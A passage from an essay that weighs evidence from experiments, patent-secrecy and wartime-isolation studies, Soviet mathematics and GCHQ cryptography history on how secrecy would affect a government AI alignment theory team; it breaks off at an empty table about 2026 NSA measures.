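Prepublication review might allow a government team to publish finished papers but make it impractical to share drafts. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested a similar difference in a two-week programming contest. They randomly assigned 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists to groups that worked on the same problem in computational biology. In some groups, participants could immediately inspect and reuse each other's attempts, while in the others they could not see them until the contest ended. Each group had its own ranking and prizes, from a total of $18,000.

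Their earlier working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), reports that the open groups had fewer participants, who worked less but produced better solutions on average. They concentrated on the approaches that were already doing well. People in the secret groups worked more and tried a wider range of approaches, with more uneven results.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, concludes that sharing work in progress is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution. When they don't, waiting until the end to share may encourage them to test more ideas. Nobody has a working solution to alignment, so by that reasoning a government theory team could benefit from keeping its drafts private.

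This is hard to apply to a secret project for two reasons. First, secrecy in the contest lasted two weeks, and everyone knew when it would end, whereas a classified result may stay secret for years. Second, participants competed for prizes, so sharing a good idea helped a rival. A salaried theorist has less reason to hold back, and secrecy may reduce the theorist's effort by removing the chance of public recognition. Boudreau and Lakhani also had few groups to compare, because each had to be large. They warn against concluding from their experiment that openness generally produces better solutions at lower cost, and put more weight on the trade-off between reusing ideas and trying varied ones.

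### A team that can read but not write

A theorist with a security clearance can usually still read the Alignment Forum, so researchers on a classified project could probably follow public work without sharing their own. Most of the experiments above did not test this arrangement, because in them information travelled in both directions.

In Zollman's example, suppose D joins a secret project and can see C's results, but C cannot see D's. If both get bad results, D's belief falls to 0.46 and D gives up, just as if everyone had shared, so the project loses the advantage of an independent attempt. Now suppose C gets a bad result and D a good one. D's belief ends at 0.66, where it began, and D continues. But C knows only about the bad result, falls to 0.41 and gives up. With full sharing, C would have stayed at 0.51 and continued testing. Because of the secrecy, the public field loses an approach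 that might work, and D cannot learn from the experiments C would have run.

In this model, D loses only other people's data, whereas the isolation objection is mainly about losing their criticism. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) comes closer to representing that loss. It simulates groups of 16 agents searching a hilly landscape, where each agent can see nearby points and some more distant ones that match its skill. An agent can copy a neighbour's better solution or collaborate by learning what its neighbours' skills reveal around its own position. To collaborate, an agent has to let others look at its own problem, while copying requires only reading.

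When the agents only copied, those arranged in a line, with at most two neighbours each, did better than a fully connected group. On difficult landscapes, copying made the group's best solution worse than if everyone had worked alone, because the agents explored fewer possibilities. When they mostly collaborated, the fully connected group did better. The best arrangement for a theory team may therefore depend on whether its members use the Forum to find ideas or to get objections to their own.

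Akçakır and colleagues give a real example of collaboration. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of a blog to help find a new proof of a known theorem. After six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments, Gowers announced that they had succeeded. The participants ranged from schoolteachers to another Fields Medal winner. A team that could only read the thread would have learned the proof, but could not have asked the participants about an unfinished proof of its own.

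The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat. A theorist who reads an objection to someone else's definition can often see that it also applies to their own. Team members can also collaborate with each other, and the more varied their backgrounds, the less they would need outsiders. But they could not ask outsiders about a problem known only within the team.

Reading may also reduce the team's own efforts. In the model in *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022), people with more contacts experiment less because they can wait for others to succeed, and people are best off with a moderate number of contacts. A read-only team could guard against relying on others' efforts, and against copying whatever is popular, by having some members work on a problem for a month before they read what others have written about it.

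### A team that can do neither

A project at a remote site with monitored communications might keep its theorists from following public work as well as from contributing to it. The best argument for this isolation is that they would be less likely to share the public field's mistakes, and might try an approach that it had dropped too early. But the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment succeeded only after players began to visit other pairs, and Zollman's most reliable networks still connected everyone, at least indirectly.

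Public researchers would serve as a backup for the government's project. If the two groups worked on the same problem independently, at least one would be more likely to find a solution. This helps only if the successful group can tell the other in time. A public solution could easily reach the project once its theorists started reading public work again. A secret solution could reach the public only if officials released it, although the project could still use it on the government's own systems.

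A temporary break might therefore be better than permanent isolation. For example, the team could work alone for three months, then spend a month reading public work and publishing its unclassified results. Its reviewers would have to finish within that month, which the current system does not guarantee.

### Compartments inside one project

The experiments apply best to compartments within a project, where people can work in small groups and still meet. The sub-teams in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan closely resemble the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, because they would regularly compare results. Separation was useful in the experiments because the groups also met, which the need-to-know rule might prevent between compartments of the MAGIC facility.

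Compartments may help some parts of research and hinder others. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave groups of 16 people a problem resembling the detective game Clue. People in tightly knit clusters together found more varied facts but proposed fewer different theories. The clustered groups still solved the problem best overall. If compartments had the same effect, they might help a project that tests models for many kinds of failure, but a theory team might need people outside its compartment to suggest other explanations.

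A project could let one or two theorists move between compartments, as players moved between pairs in the remedy experiment. Those theorists would need access to all the information in the compartments, which would weaken the protection against leaks. The project could reduce this risk by letting the theorists carry only abstract definitions and proofs, without the test results that prompted the work.

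### Problems without a score

Every experiment described here gave people a score, or at least a problem with a correct answer. In Brackbill and Centola's trials, the software alerted people when a new solution was worse and returned them to their old one. A theorist who proposes a worse definition of honesty gets no such warning. Even a proof may not settle whether a proposal is an improvement, as Barnes's objection to the 2025 debate protocol showed.

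The researchers in Zollman's model can get misleading results by chance, but they all interpret results correctly. If they instead treated a meaningless result as favourable, more experiments would make them more confident in the mistake. Working separately would not help if they all misread the result in the same way. They would need someone who interpreted it differently. Critics of small secret teams worry about this kind of error, but the model leaves it out.

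Some researchers may also care more about defending a conclusion than about finding the right one. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to win over the rest of the community, and well-connected groups do better. A secret project might have this problem if its managers had already promised that a method would work, because theorists who disagreed would have fewer people to back them up.

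Finding a good idea is also different from getting other people to agree on it. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, by the economist Paul David, models a research community whose ability to settle a question depends heavily on whether its members cooperate and disclose what they know. What they agree on also depends on the order of events, so it may be wrong. Still, an alignment method meant for developers outside the project needs their agreement as well as a good result. A team could find a sound definition in isolation and then face years of public objections before anyone else would use it.

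## Statistical studies of secrecy and isolation in science

Wars, laws and political upheavals have cut scientists off from each other's work for years, much longer than the hours or weeks an experiment lasts. Economists have used records from these periods to estimate how much the separation reduced scientists' output. They usually compare the change in the separated group's output with the change in a similar group that the event barely affected, so that changes common to both groups cancel out.

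Secrecy prevents outsiders from building on the hidden work, and it may also prevent insiders from using outside work or getting outsiders to criticise their own. The isolation objection is about the effect on insiders, but most of the studies measure the effect on outsiders. The exceptions are a study of scientists during and after the First World War and part of a study of secret patents.

### Inventions that other people could not see

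During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate how longer secrecy affected later inventions.

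Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, which later patents cited more often anyway, so Gross looked at how the citation gap between secret and open patents changed with the filing date. Among inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left open, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it.

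The estimate would be wrong if officials had become choosier during the war, because the patents kept secret in 1945 would have covered better inventions. But officials ordered secrecy for 40 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1945, up from about 25 percent in 1941, which gives little sign of a higher standard. Owners should also have cited their own patents more if the inventions were better, but their citations show no such pattern. Longer secrecy apparently did not stop inventors from building on their own secret inventions.

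Gross found no detectable loss of citations for companies with wartime research contracts. These contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers, which may have made up for some of the readers they lost. A secret theory project could similarly show its work to a panel of cleared critics.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied more recent secrecy orders, on 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Other inventors can't cite a patent while it is secret, so the study looked at the older public patents that secret patents built on. It compared these with similar older patents that open patents in the same field built on. The patents compared had received the same number of citations when the secrecy order began, so they looked equally promising. The researchers then counted how many later patents built on each.

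Older patents like A led to 40 percent fewer new inventions than patents like B while the order was in force, and the shortfall continued after it ended. The comparison could be biased if officials noticed a difference between A and B that the matching missed. Defence companies may also have filed fewer patents without inventing less, but the drop was similar among companies outside the defence industry. The orders both silenced inventors and delayed their patent rights, so the 40 percent does not measure the effect of silence alone.

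Both patent studies suggest that a secret theory team could slow down other alignment researchers even if its own work did not suffer.

### The companies that received the orders

Gross also compared how often the affected companies and inventors patented before and after the war. The more of a company's wartime applications in a field were secret, the less likely it was to patent in that field afterwards. The estimates imply that a company whose applications were all secret would be 24 to 30 percentage points less likely to file any patents in that field in each five-year period from 1946 to 1960 than a company with almost no secret applications. The effect was strongest among small companies, and there was no clear effect among companies with wartime research contracts.

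These insiders lost the chance to profit from an invention. Isolation did not cause their loss, because the companies could still read whatever their competitors published. Some of them may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Falling demand for military technology could have produced a similar pattern, although the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

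Theorists have no product to sell, but they want credit for their results, so the finding is more relevant to recruitment than to isolation. If theorists respond as these companies did, some will leave a subject once they learn they cannot publish on it.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The best evidence on isolated researchers comes from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018). World War I divided scientists into Allied and Central camps, and Germany was the leading scientific power in the Central camp. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven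 between 1915 and 1918.

After 1914, scientists' citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to their citations of research from their own country. Their citations of prewar enemy research did not fall, so most of them seem to have missed the new papers rather than refused to cite them.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the other camp's best research with scientists who had depended on their own country's. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to what became the enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'.

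Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers from the other camp lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Highly productive scientists lost far more papers than less productive ones. In fields that depended heavily on enemy research, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by an amount about equal to the pre-war chance, though such papers were so rare that this estimate is very rough.

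If a secret theory team of 12 suffered the same one-third loss, it would produce as much as eight people working in the open. The government could restore the quantity of work by hiring six more theorists, but that would help much less if most of the loss was in the few ideas that mattered.

War could have disrupted the biochemists' work in other ways, such as by taking their students or moving them to weapons research. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, allowed for each country's war deaths or counted only papers in journals from the scientists' own camp. They also found a sharp break after 1914 within the United States, where no battles took place. The affected fields had been gaining ground before the war, so the fall did not continue an earlier decline. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, although German journals were arriving almost on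 time again by 1927. Either a few years of isolation did lasting damage, or something besides missing journals was also holding these fields back.

A theorist on a classified project could read a new Alignment Forum post within minutes, while the biochemists waited more than a year for some journals. However, the biochemists could show a draft to any colleague in America and publish the result. Iaria and colleagues could not measure informal discussion, so they could not separate the effect of losing access to journals from the effect of losing conversation. Their estimate is most relevant to a project that stopped its theorists from following public work, and is much weaker evidence about a team that can read everything but not reply.

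The estimate may also apply to alignment researchers outside government. If a government hired the best theorists and classified their results, these researchers would lose access to the best work in their field, as the biochemists did.

Short delays seem to have done less harm. During the war, the British journal *Nature* took 27 days to reach Harvard instead of ten. Compared with scientists who had relied on enemy research, those who had relied on research from allied countries lost about half as much output, and the estimate is so uncertain that they may have lost none. A month's delay may therefore matter little to someone who reads finished papers, although it would stall an exchange of comments.

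### Soviet mathematics

Soviet mathematicians are the closest case to alignment theorists, because they also worked mainly with definitions and proofs. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how the Soviet government controlled mathematicians' travel, letters and choice of where to publish. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin and accused him of, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively in the Soviet Union and in Russian. After Victor Kac defected in 1977, he and a former adviser in Moscow had to publish their joint work under Italian pseudonyms, because the adviser would otherwise have needed official permission.

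Soviet mathematicians were isolated from the West, but they had many colleagues at home. Borjas and Doran count about 12,000 who published between 1970 and 1989. They had their own journals, and large schools such as the one Andrey Kolmogorov built in Moscow over four decades. A government theory team might have a dozen members and no journal, so the Soviet achievements are weak evidence that it would do well.

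Separation made the Soviet Union and the United States good at different areas of mathematics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. The differences depended a lot on where a gifted founder happened to work. Kolmogorov's student Vladimir Arnold started symplectic topology, a new branch of geometry, and Americans did less in several related areas because they had no equivalent of Kolmogorov and Arnold. Soviet mathematicians never matched American work on the topology of manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension. One American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought that politics also played a role, and that people avoided statistics because it meant handling sensitive data.

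As in Zollman's model and Derex and Boyd's experiment, the two sides had tried different things while separated, and these differences became useful once they could talk. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, came from a community that had worked a great deal on such problems, and Diaconis expected the two of them to solve it together.

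Separation can also lead people to repeat each other's work. Borjas and Doran give the example of NASA, which in 1962 announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959, even though English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961. American mathematicians also seem to have overlooked available work. After 1990, the share of their citations that went to older Soviet papers rose by about 40 percent relative to the earlier trend, although translations of many Soviet journals had existed for decades.

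Émigrés at American universities who cited their own old papers may account for some of that rise. But the rise also fits Diaconis's experience, since people often find the right paper by asking someone who knows the subject. A team that can read but not write would miss this help.

#### The American response

Borjas and Doran's main estimate is of how the Soviet collapse affected American mathematicians, who had never been isolated. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran compared Americans who worked in the same fields as the Soviets with those who worked in other fields. An American whose work overlapped perfectly with the Soviets' would have published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work didn't overlap at all. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period,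 so the loss was about a third. Americans in the overlapping fields were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing.

The émigrés published about as many papers as the Americans no longer wrote, so the Americans' lower output does not show that isolation had been good for mathematics. The two groups competed for jobs, journal space and readers' time, all of which were limited. The number of university posts hardly grew, and in 1991 an unprecedented 12 percent of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed. Ending a government theory team's secrecy would cause little of this competition for jobs if the members kept their posts.

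New ideas and new competitors arrived in the same fields at the same time, so the estimate combines the Americans' gains from the ideas with their losses from the competition. The most exposed Americans had been publishing slightly more each year before 1990, which is evidence against the explanation that those fields were already in decline.

The study's descriptive figures do include the Soviet mathematicians. Those who moved to the United States averaged about 1.3 papers a year between 1978 and 1991 and 1.6 between 1992 and 2008. Among those who stayed, the average fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. These figures don't measure the harm done by isolation, because the émigrés were unusually productive before they left, and Borjas and Doran could identify them as émigrés only if they published after 1992. Those who stayed also had to work through an economic crisis.

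### Cheaper access and new researchers

Openness can also change who works on a problem. In the late 1990s, agreements by the US National Institutes of Health made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research based on these mice with research based on mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of directions. The paper also found that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new mice. The comparison would be misleading if the agreements covered mice that were about to become popular anyway.

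In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, by contrast, people who could see each other's attempts tried fewer approaches. A likely reason for the difference is that the cost of the mice had kept some researchers out altogether, whereas everyone in the contest could already take part, so openness mainly gave them more to copy.

Public drafts in alignment theory could have both effects. But mice are a research tool, so access to an unreleased AI model is a closer parallel. If a government let outside theorists test its models, it might gain some of the same variety even if its own team's drafts stayed secret.

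### Counting papers and measuring progress

Patent examiners, not inventors, probably added most of the citations in Gross's data. A citation therefore shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that one inventor learned from the other. Citations are good enough for counting follow-on inventions but are weak evidence of how ideas spread.

Because the war had distorted citations, Iaria and colleagues also counted words that first appeared in the titles of scientific papers, such as "isotope" and "hormone". Scientists cut off from leading research introduced fewer new words, and fewer that later appeared in patents. This measure would work badly for alignment theory, where anyone can coin a term for a confused idea. Counting new terms would give "obfuscated arguments", which named a real problem, no more weight than a name for a mistake.

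Other counts have similar problems. A proposed definition of honesty could collect dozens of citations from people who refute it. Gurkenglas's question about the 2025 debate protocol exposed an unstated assumption, but it would not count as a publication. A team cut off from such questions might publish more, because fewer people would find its mistakes.

Averages are also less informative in a small field. Among American mathematicians who published anything between 1978 and 2008, the most common number of papers was one and of citations zero. A fall of a third in the average is still informative across thousands of people, but among 12 theorists almost everything may depend on whether one of them has a particular idea. Iaria and colleagues could also use nearly a century of citations to judge which papers had been important, and conceptual alignment research is far too young for that.

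To get better evidence, a government could give two teams the same unclassified problem and let only one discuss it publicly for a year. Outside theorists could then judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Two teams would be too few for a reliable statistical estimate, but expert judges could spot a broken definition that would look like progress in a count of papers.

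## Cryptography as a case of secret and public mathematics

In the 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and researchers at American universities independently solved the same problem in cryptography. Only the Americans published, because GCHQ kept its work secret. The two groups also had different users in mind, so secrecy doesn't explain every difference in what they achieved. But both worked mainly with definitions and proofs, as alignment theorists do, and GCHQ has since released enough papers to compare the two groups' work.

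### Encryption without a shared secret

Before these discoveries, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard huge quantities of keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought it was obviously impossible to communicate securely without some shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it.

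James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. In the report's scheme, the person receiving a phone call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the recipient knows what the noise was and can subtract it. The caller needs no key, because the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he took a few minutes to prove that they could. His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own:

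1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in table 1 and sends the sender the result. The random number is the private key, and the result is the public key.
2. The sender looks up the public key and the message together in table 2 and sends back the result.
3. The recipient looks up that result and the private key in table 3, which gives the message.

If the tables are large and random enough, an interceptor cannot work backwards to the private key. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had shown that the idea was possible but not how to use it.

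Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He had left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford and was looking for more practical work. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that a colleague, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him in very mathematical terms, as a search for a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cocks thought of multiplying prime numbers and worked out the basic method overnight. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, explains it in about a page. With very small numbers, it works like this:

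1. The recipient picks two primes, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and announces their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 2. The sender raises 2 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18.
3. The recipient uses the primes to calculate two smaller powers, 5 and 3. The fifth power of 18 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the third power of 18 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both remainders is the message, 2.

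Anyone can factor 35 into 5 and 7. But if the product had 100 digits, an interceptor would need about ten trillion trillion steps to factor it, by Cocks's estimate, while the sender and recipient would still have little computing to do.

Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) proposed a different method, which resembles putting two padlocks on one box. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back. The sender then removes the first lock and returns the box, which the recipient can now open. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, later found a simpler version. Two people openly agree on a starting number, and each picks a secret power. Each raises the starting number to their secret power and sends the result to the other, then raises the number they receive to their secret power. Both end up with the same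 number, which they can use as a key because an eavesdropper cannot easily calculate it.

### Who found what first

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed in 1977 with the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case.

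| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| Method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | August 1976, though Williamson had the idea much earlier | November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | Apparently not found | 1976 |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | Not found | October 1977 |

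The secret team was therefore more than six years ahead on the basic idea and more than three years ahead on the most important method. It had no outside critics and few people working on the problem. Its lead under these conditions is strong evidence against any version of premise 3 in which isolated theorists cannot make fundamental discoveries.

The public researchers found uses and methods that GCHQ had missed. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), the British did not think of digital signatures, which let the owner of a private key mark a message so that anyone can check who sent it. Public researchers also based encryption methods on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis acknowledges that nobody in the closed community had thought of this, but the methods turned out to be weak, so GCHQ lost little.

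GCHQ chose which papers to release, so the record may omit failures and further successes. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called the evidence "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because GCHQ had released only electronic versions and would not provide copies of the originals. Diffie nevertheless accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently. Bobby Inman, a director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had also said that the NSA discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has confirmed this, and Campbell suspects that Inman meant British work that GCHQ had shared.

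### What GCHQ did with the discovery

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about Cocks's method but did not use it. Cocks thinks this was the right decision at the time. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but in the 1970s public-key encryption would have needed special hardware and still been slow. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

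Williamson had also "come to doubt the whole theory", because he had no proof that his method was secure. He hoped that someone who knew more number theory would find suitable values for it. He knew that academics were publishing relevant work on the difficulty of computations, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand it.

Campbell takes this as the main evidence that isolation hurt the team. An academic with the same doubts could have asked the best specialists anywhere, but Williamson could only ask colleagues. A theorist on a classified alignment project would probably be in the same position, able to read the public literature but not to write to the people who produced it.

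But outside specialists could not have given Williamson a proof, because nobody has proved that his method or Cocks's is secure without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. After publication, hundreds of mathematicians tried to break the public versions and failed, which gave users a reason to trust them. Even a very good secret team could not get that kind of evidence.

Schneier puts more weight on GCHQ's purpose. Soldiers receive keys through the chain of command and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, while businesses and private individuals need to all the time. He goes too far when he says that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to key management, since Ellis started from that problem. But his explanation fits well with GCHQ's failure to discover digital signatures. If he is right, a public team that worked only for the army might have missed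 them too.

Secrecy also kept the idea from people in allied governments who needed it. According to Campbell, a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first learned of digital signatures from Scientific American and started work on them immediately. By 1986, monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan was using RSA. The designer would presumably have qualified for a clearance, but nobody with access to the British papers knew that this person had a use for them. Similarly, a secret alignment team could be unaware that a colleague in another compartment needs its results.

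Cocks found he did not have enough time to follow academic research, and he learned that others had rediscovered his method when he happened to read an article in Scientific American one lunchtime. American mathematicians similarly overlooked Soviet papers that had been translated. A theorist working in secret might therefore not keep up with the Alignment Forum, even with legal access to it.

### Discussion inside a closed community

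Ellis argues that closed communities can give cryptographers enough professional contact to maintain the quality of their work while keeping it from adversaries. Cocks says that people at GCHQ shared unfinished ideas more freely than academics did. In a university seminar, he says, nobody presents a half-baked idea that doesn't work, but people at GCHQ wanted a solution and cared little about who found it. Academics who joined had to learn to share unfinished ideas.

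A secret theory team might share rough ideas internally in the same way, and its members might be more candid than they would be with strangers on the Alignment Forum. But a dozen alignment theorists would have a much smaller audience than researchers had at GCHQ, which employed many mathematicians and, like the NSA, circulated classified technical journals among its staff.

GCHQ also needed a newcomer to find a practical method for Ellis's idea. Some of those who had already failed thought the idea was crazy and that there must be a reason it could not work. Cocks says it helped that he did not know how many of them had tried. A secret team has to recruit and vet such a newcomer, who could join a public forum uninvited. GCHQ managed this because it could recruit number theorists straight from university. Britain has far fewer young alignment theorists to choose from than it had young mathematicians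 in 1973.

Public credit took even longer than practical use. GCHQ began to release the papers in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's note and shortly after Ellis died. Cocks was due to give a public talk on a related subject, and GCHQ expected awkward questions about whether he had been involved in the early work. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported that the agency declassified two of Ellis's papers only that year, after almost half a century. According to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, the NSA added all three mathematicians to its Hall of Honor in 2021. Williamson had died six years earlier.

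Cocks stayed despite all this and became GCHQ's chief mathematician. He found some reassurance in "being in the shadows". His career is evidence against premise 5, that most eligible theorists would decline, but the job market was different then. Cocks says that few people outside governments had a professional interest in cryptography, and GCHQ was one of the only places that hired people to do something close to pure mathematics. An alignment theorist today can choose between non-profits, universities and AI companies.

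### Differential cryptanalysis

Researchers working in secret sometimes did develop what they found. Around 1974, a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and which became the best-known civilian cipher. The team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics did not publish until 1990.

An attacker using differential cryptanalysis gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. A good cipher makes the difference between the two encrypted versions look random. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke a version with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer.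 Their attack was also faster than trying every possible key on versions with up to 15 rounds.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the narrow margin was deliberate, because the team had built in safeguards against the attack from the start. As a result, an attacker on the full cipher needs more than a million gigabytes of chosen messages. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them about the safeguards shortly before they sent the book to the publisher. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

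Here a closed group stayed ahead for about 16 years and put its knowledge into a widely used product, DES. Users got the protection without having to know what it was for. A government alignment team might do the same by secretly discovering how a training method fails and then telling companies to avoid it. But the companies would have to trust advice that came without an explanation. Many academics had not trusted the unexplained choices in DES, and some suspected that the NSA had arranged a hidden weakness.

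Secrecy also left other designers exposed. Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their attack in response to FEAL, a cipher that Japanese researchers had published in the 1980s without adequate protection against such attacks. If a secret alignment team discovered a dangerous failure and told only the companies it worked with, developers elsewhere could make the same mistake for years. An unsafe AI system may also harm the government that kept the secret, which gives that government a stronger reason to warn foreigners than the NSA had about FEAL.

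### The dispute over public cryptography, 1977 to 1981

American officials had tolerated academic cryptography while there was little of it. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's main paper. He warned that researchers who published or presented work on encryption might break arms export rules, which covered cryptography as well as weapons. The letter was private, and the NSA denied any part in it.

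It still had an effect, although nobody was prosecuted. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered copies of their paper to readers of Scientific American, and MIT delayed mailing them for months while lawyers studied the rules. At a conference at Cornell University that October, Hellman gave talks that two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had been due to give. Stanford's lawyers had advised the change because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

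Patent secrecy law lets the government silence inventors who have never worked for it. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, then looked for an agreement with academics. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida sat on the group and dissented. In the first years the NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers it received, but authors who expected an objection could choose not to send theirs, so this is weak evidence of how strict a compulsory review would have been.

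These researchers were outside government and won most of the argument. A theorist inside government could not ignore a reviewer or rely on a university to protest. The months lost at MIT are also relevant to premise 2, that secrecy rules would keep theorists out of public discussion, because one employee's reading of an export rule caused the delay. A cautious manager at a government institute could hold up a harmless post for a much weaker reason.

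### The Heilbronn Institute

As chief mathematician, Cocks tried to bring academic ideas into GCHQ. He first sponsored research posts at British universities and later set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on projects that GCHQ directs and can spend the other half on open research. Cocks wanted the institute to suit an academic career as well as give people difficult problems to work on.

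A split post deals with several of the obstacles. A mathematician who expects to return to a university can keep publishing, and GCHQ gets someone who hears about new results at seminars instead of reading about them in a magazine. The mathematician must still pass security vetting, so the arrangement doesn't help people whom the rules exclude.

Splitting time between secret and public work would also be harder in alignment theory. A number theorist can work on codes for GCHQ and on an unrelated question about whole numbers, and a reviewer can easily tell the two apart. That separation would be missing for a theorist who studied deceptive behaviour in a secret model and wrote public posts about honesty, because the subjects overlap. The theorist could do secret work outside their main subject, as when a specialist in agent foundations helps with the project's cybersecurity, but the project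 would then get little from the specialist's knowledge of alignment.

### Code-breaking by AI in 2026

In December 2026, the old argument between the NSA and public cryptographers resumed, this time over AI companies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency and CAISI that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

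On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had independently discovered, during tests of its unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have mathematical flaws. These flaws do not affect the new American standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

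Reuters reported the NSA's further plans in a story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The story relied on two anonymous sources, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
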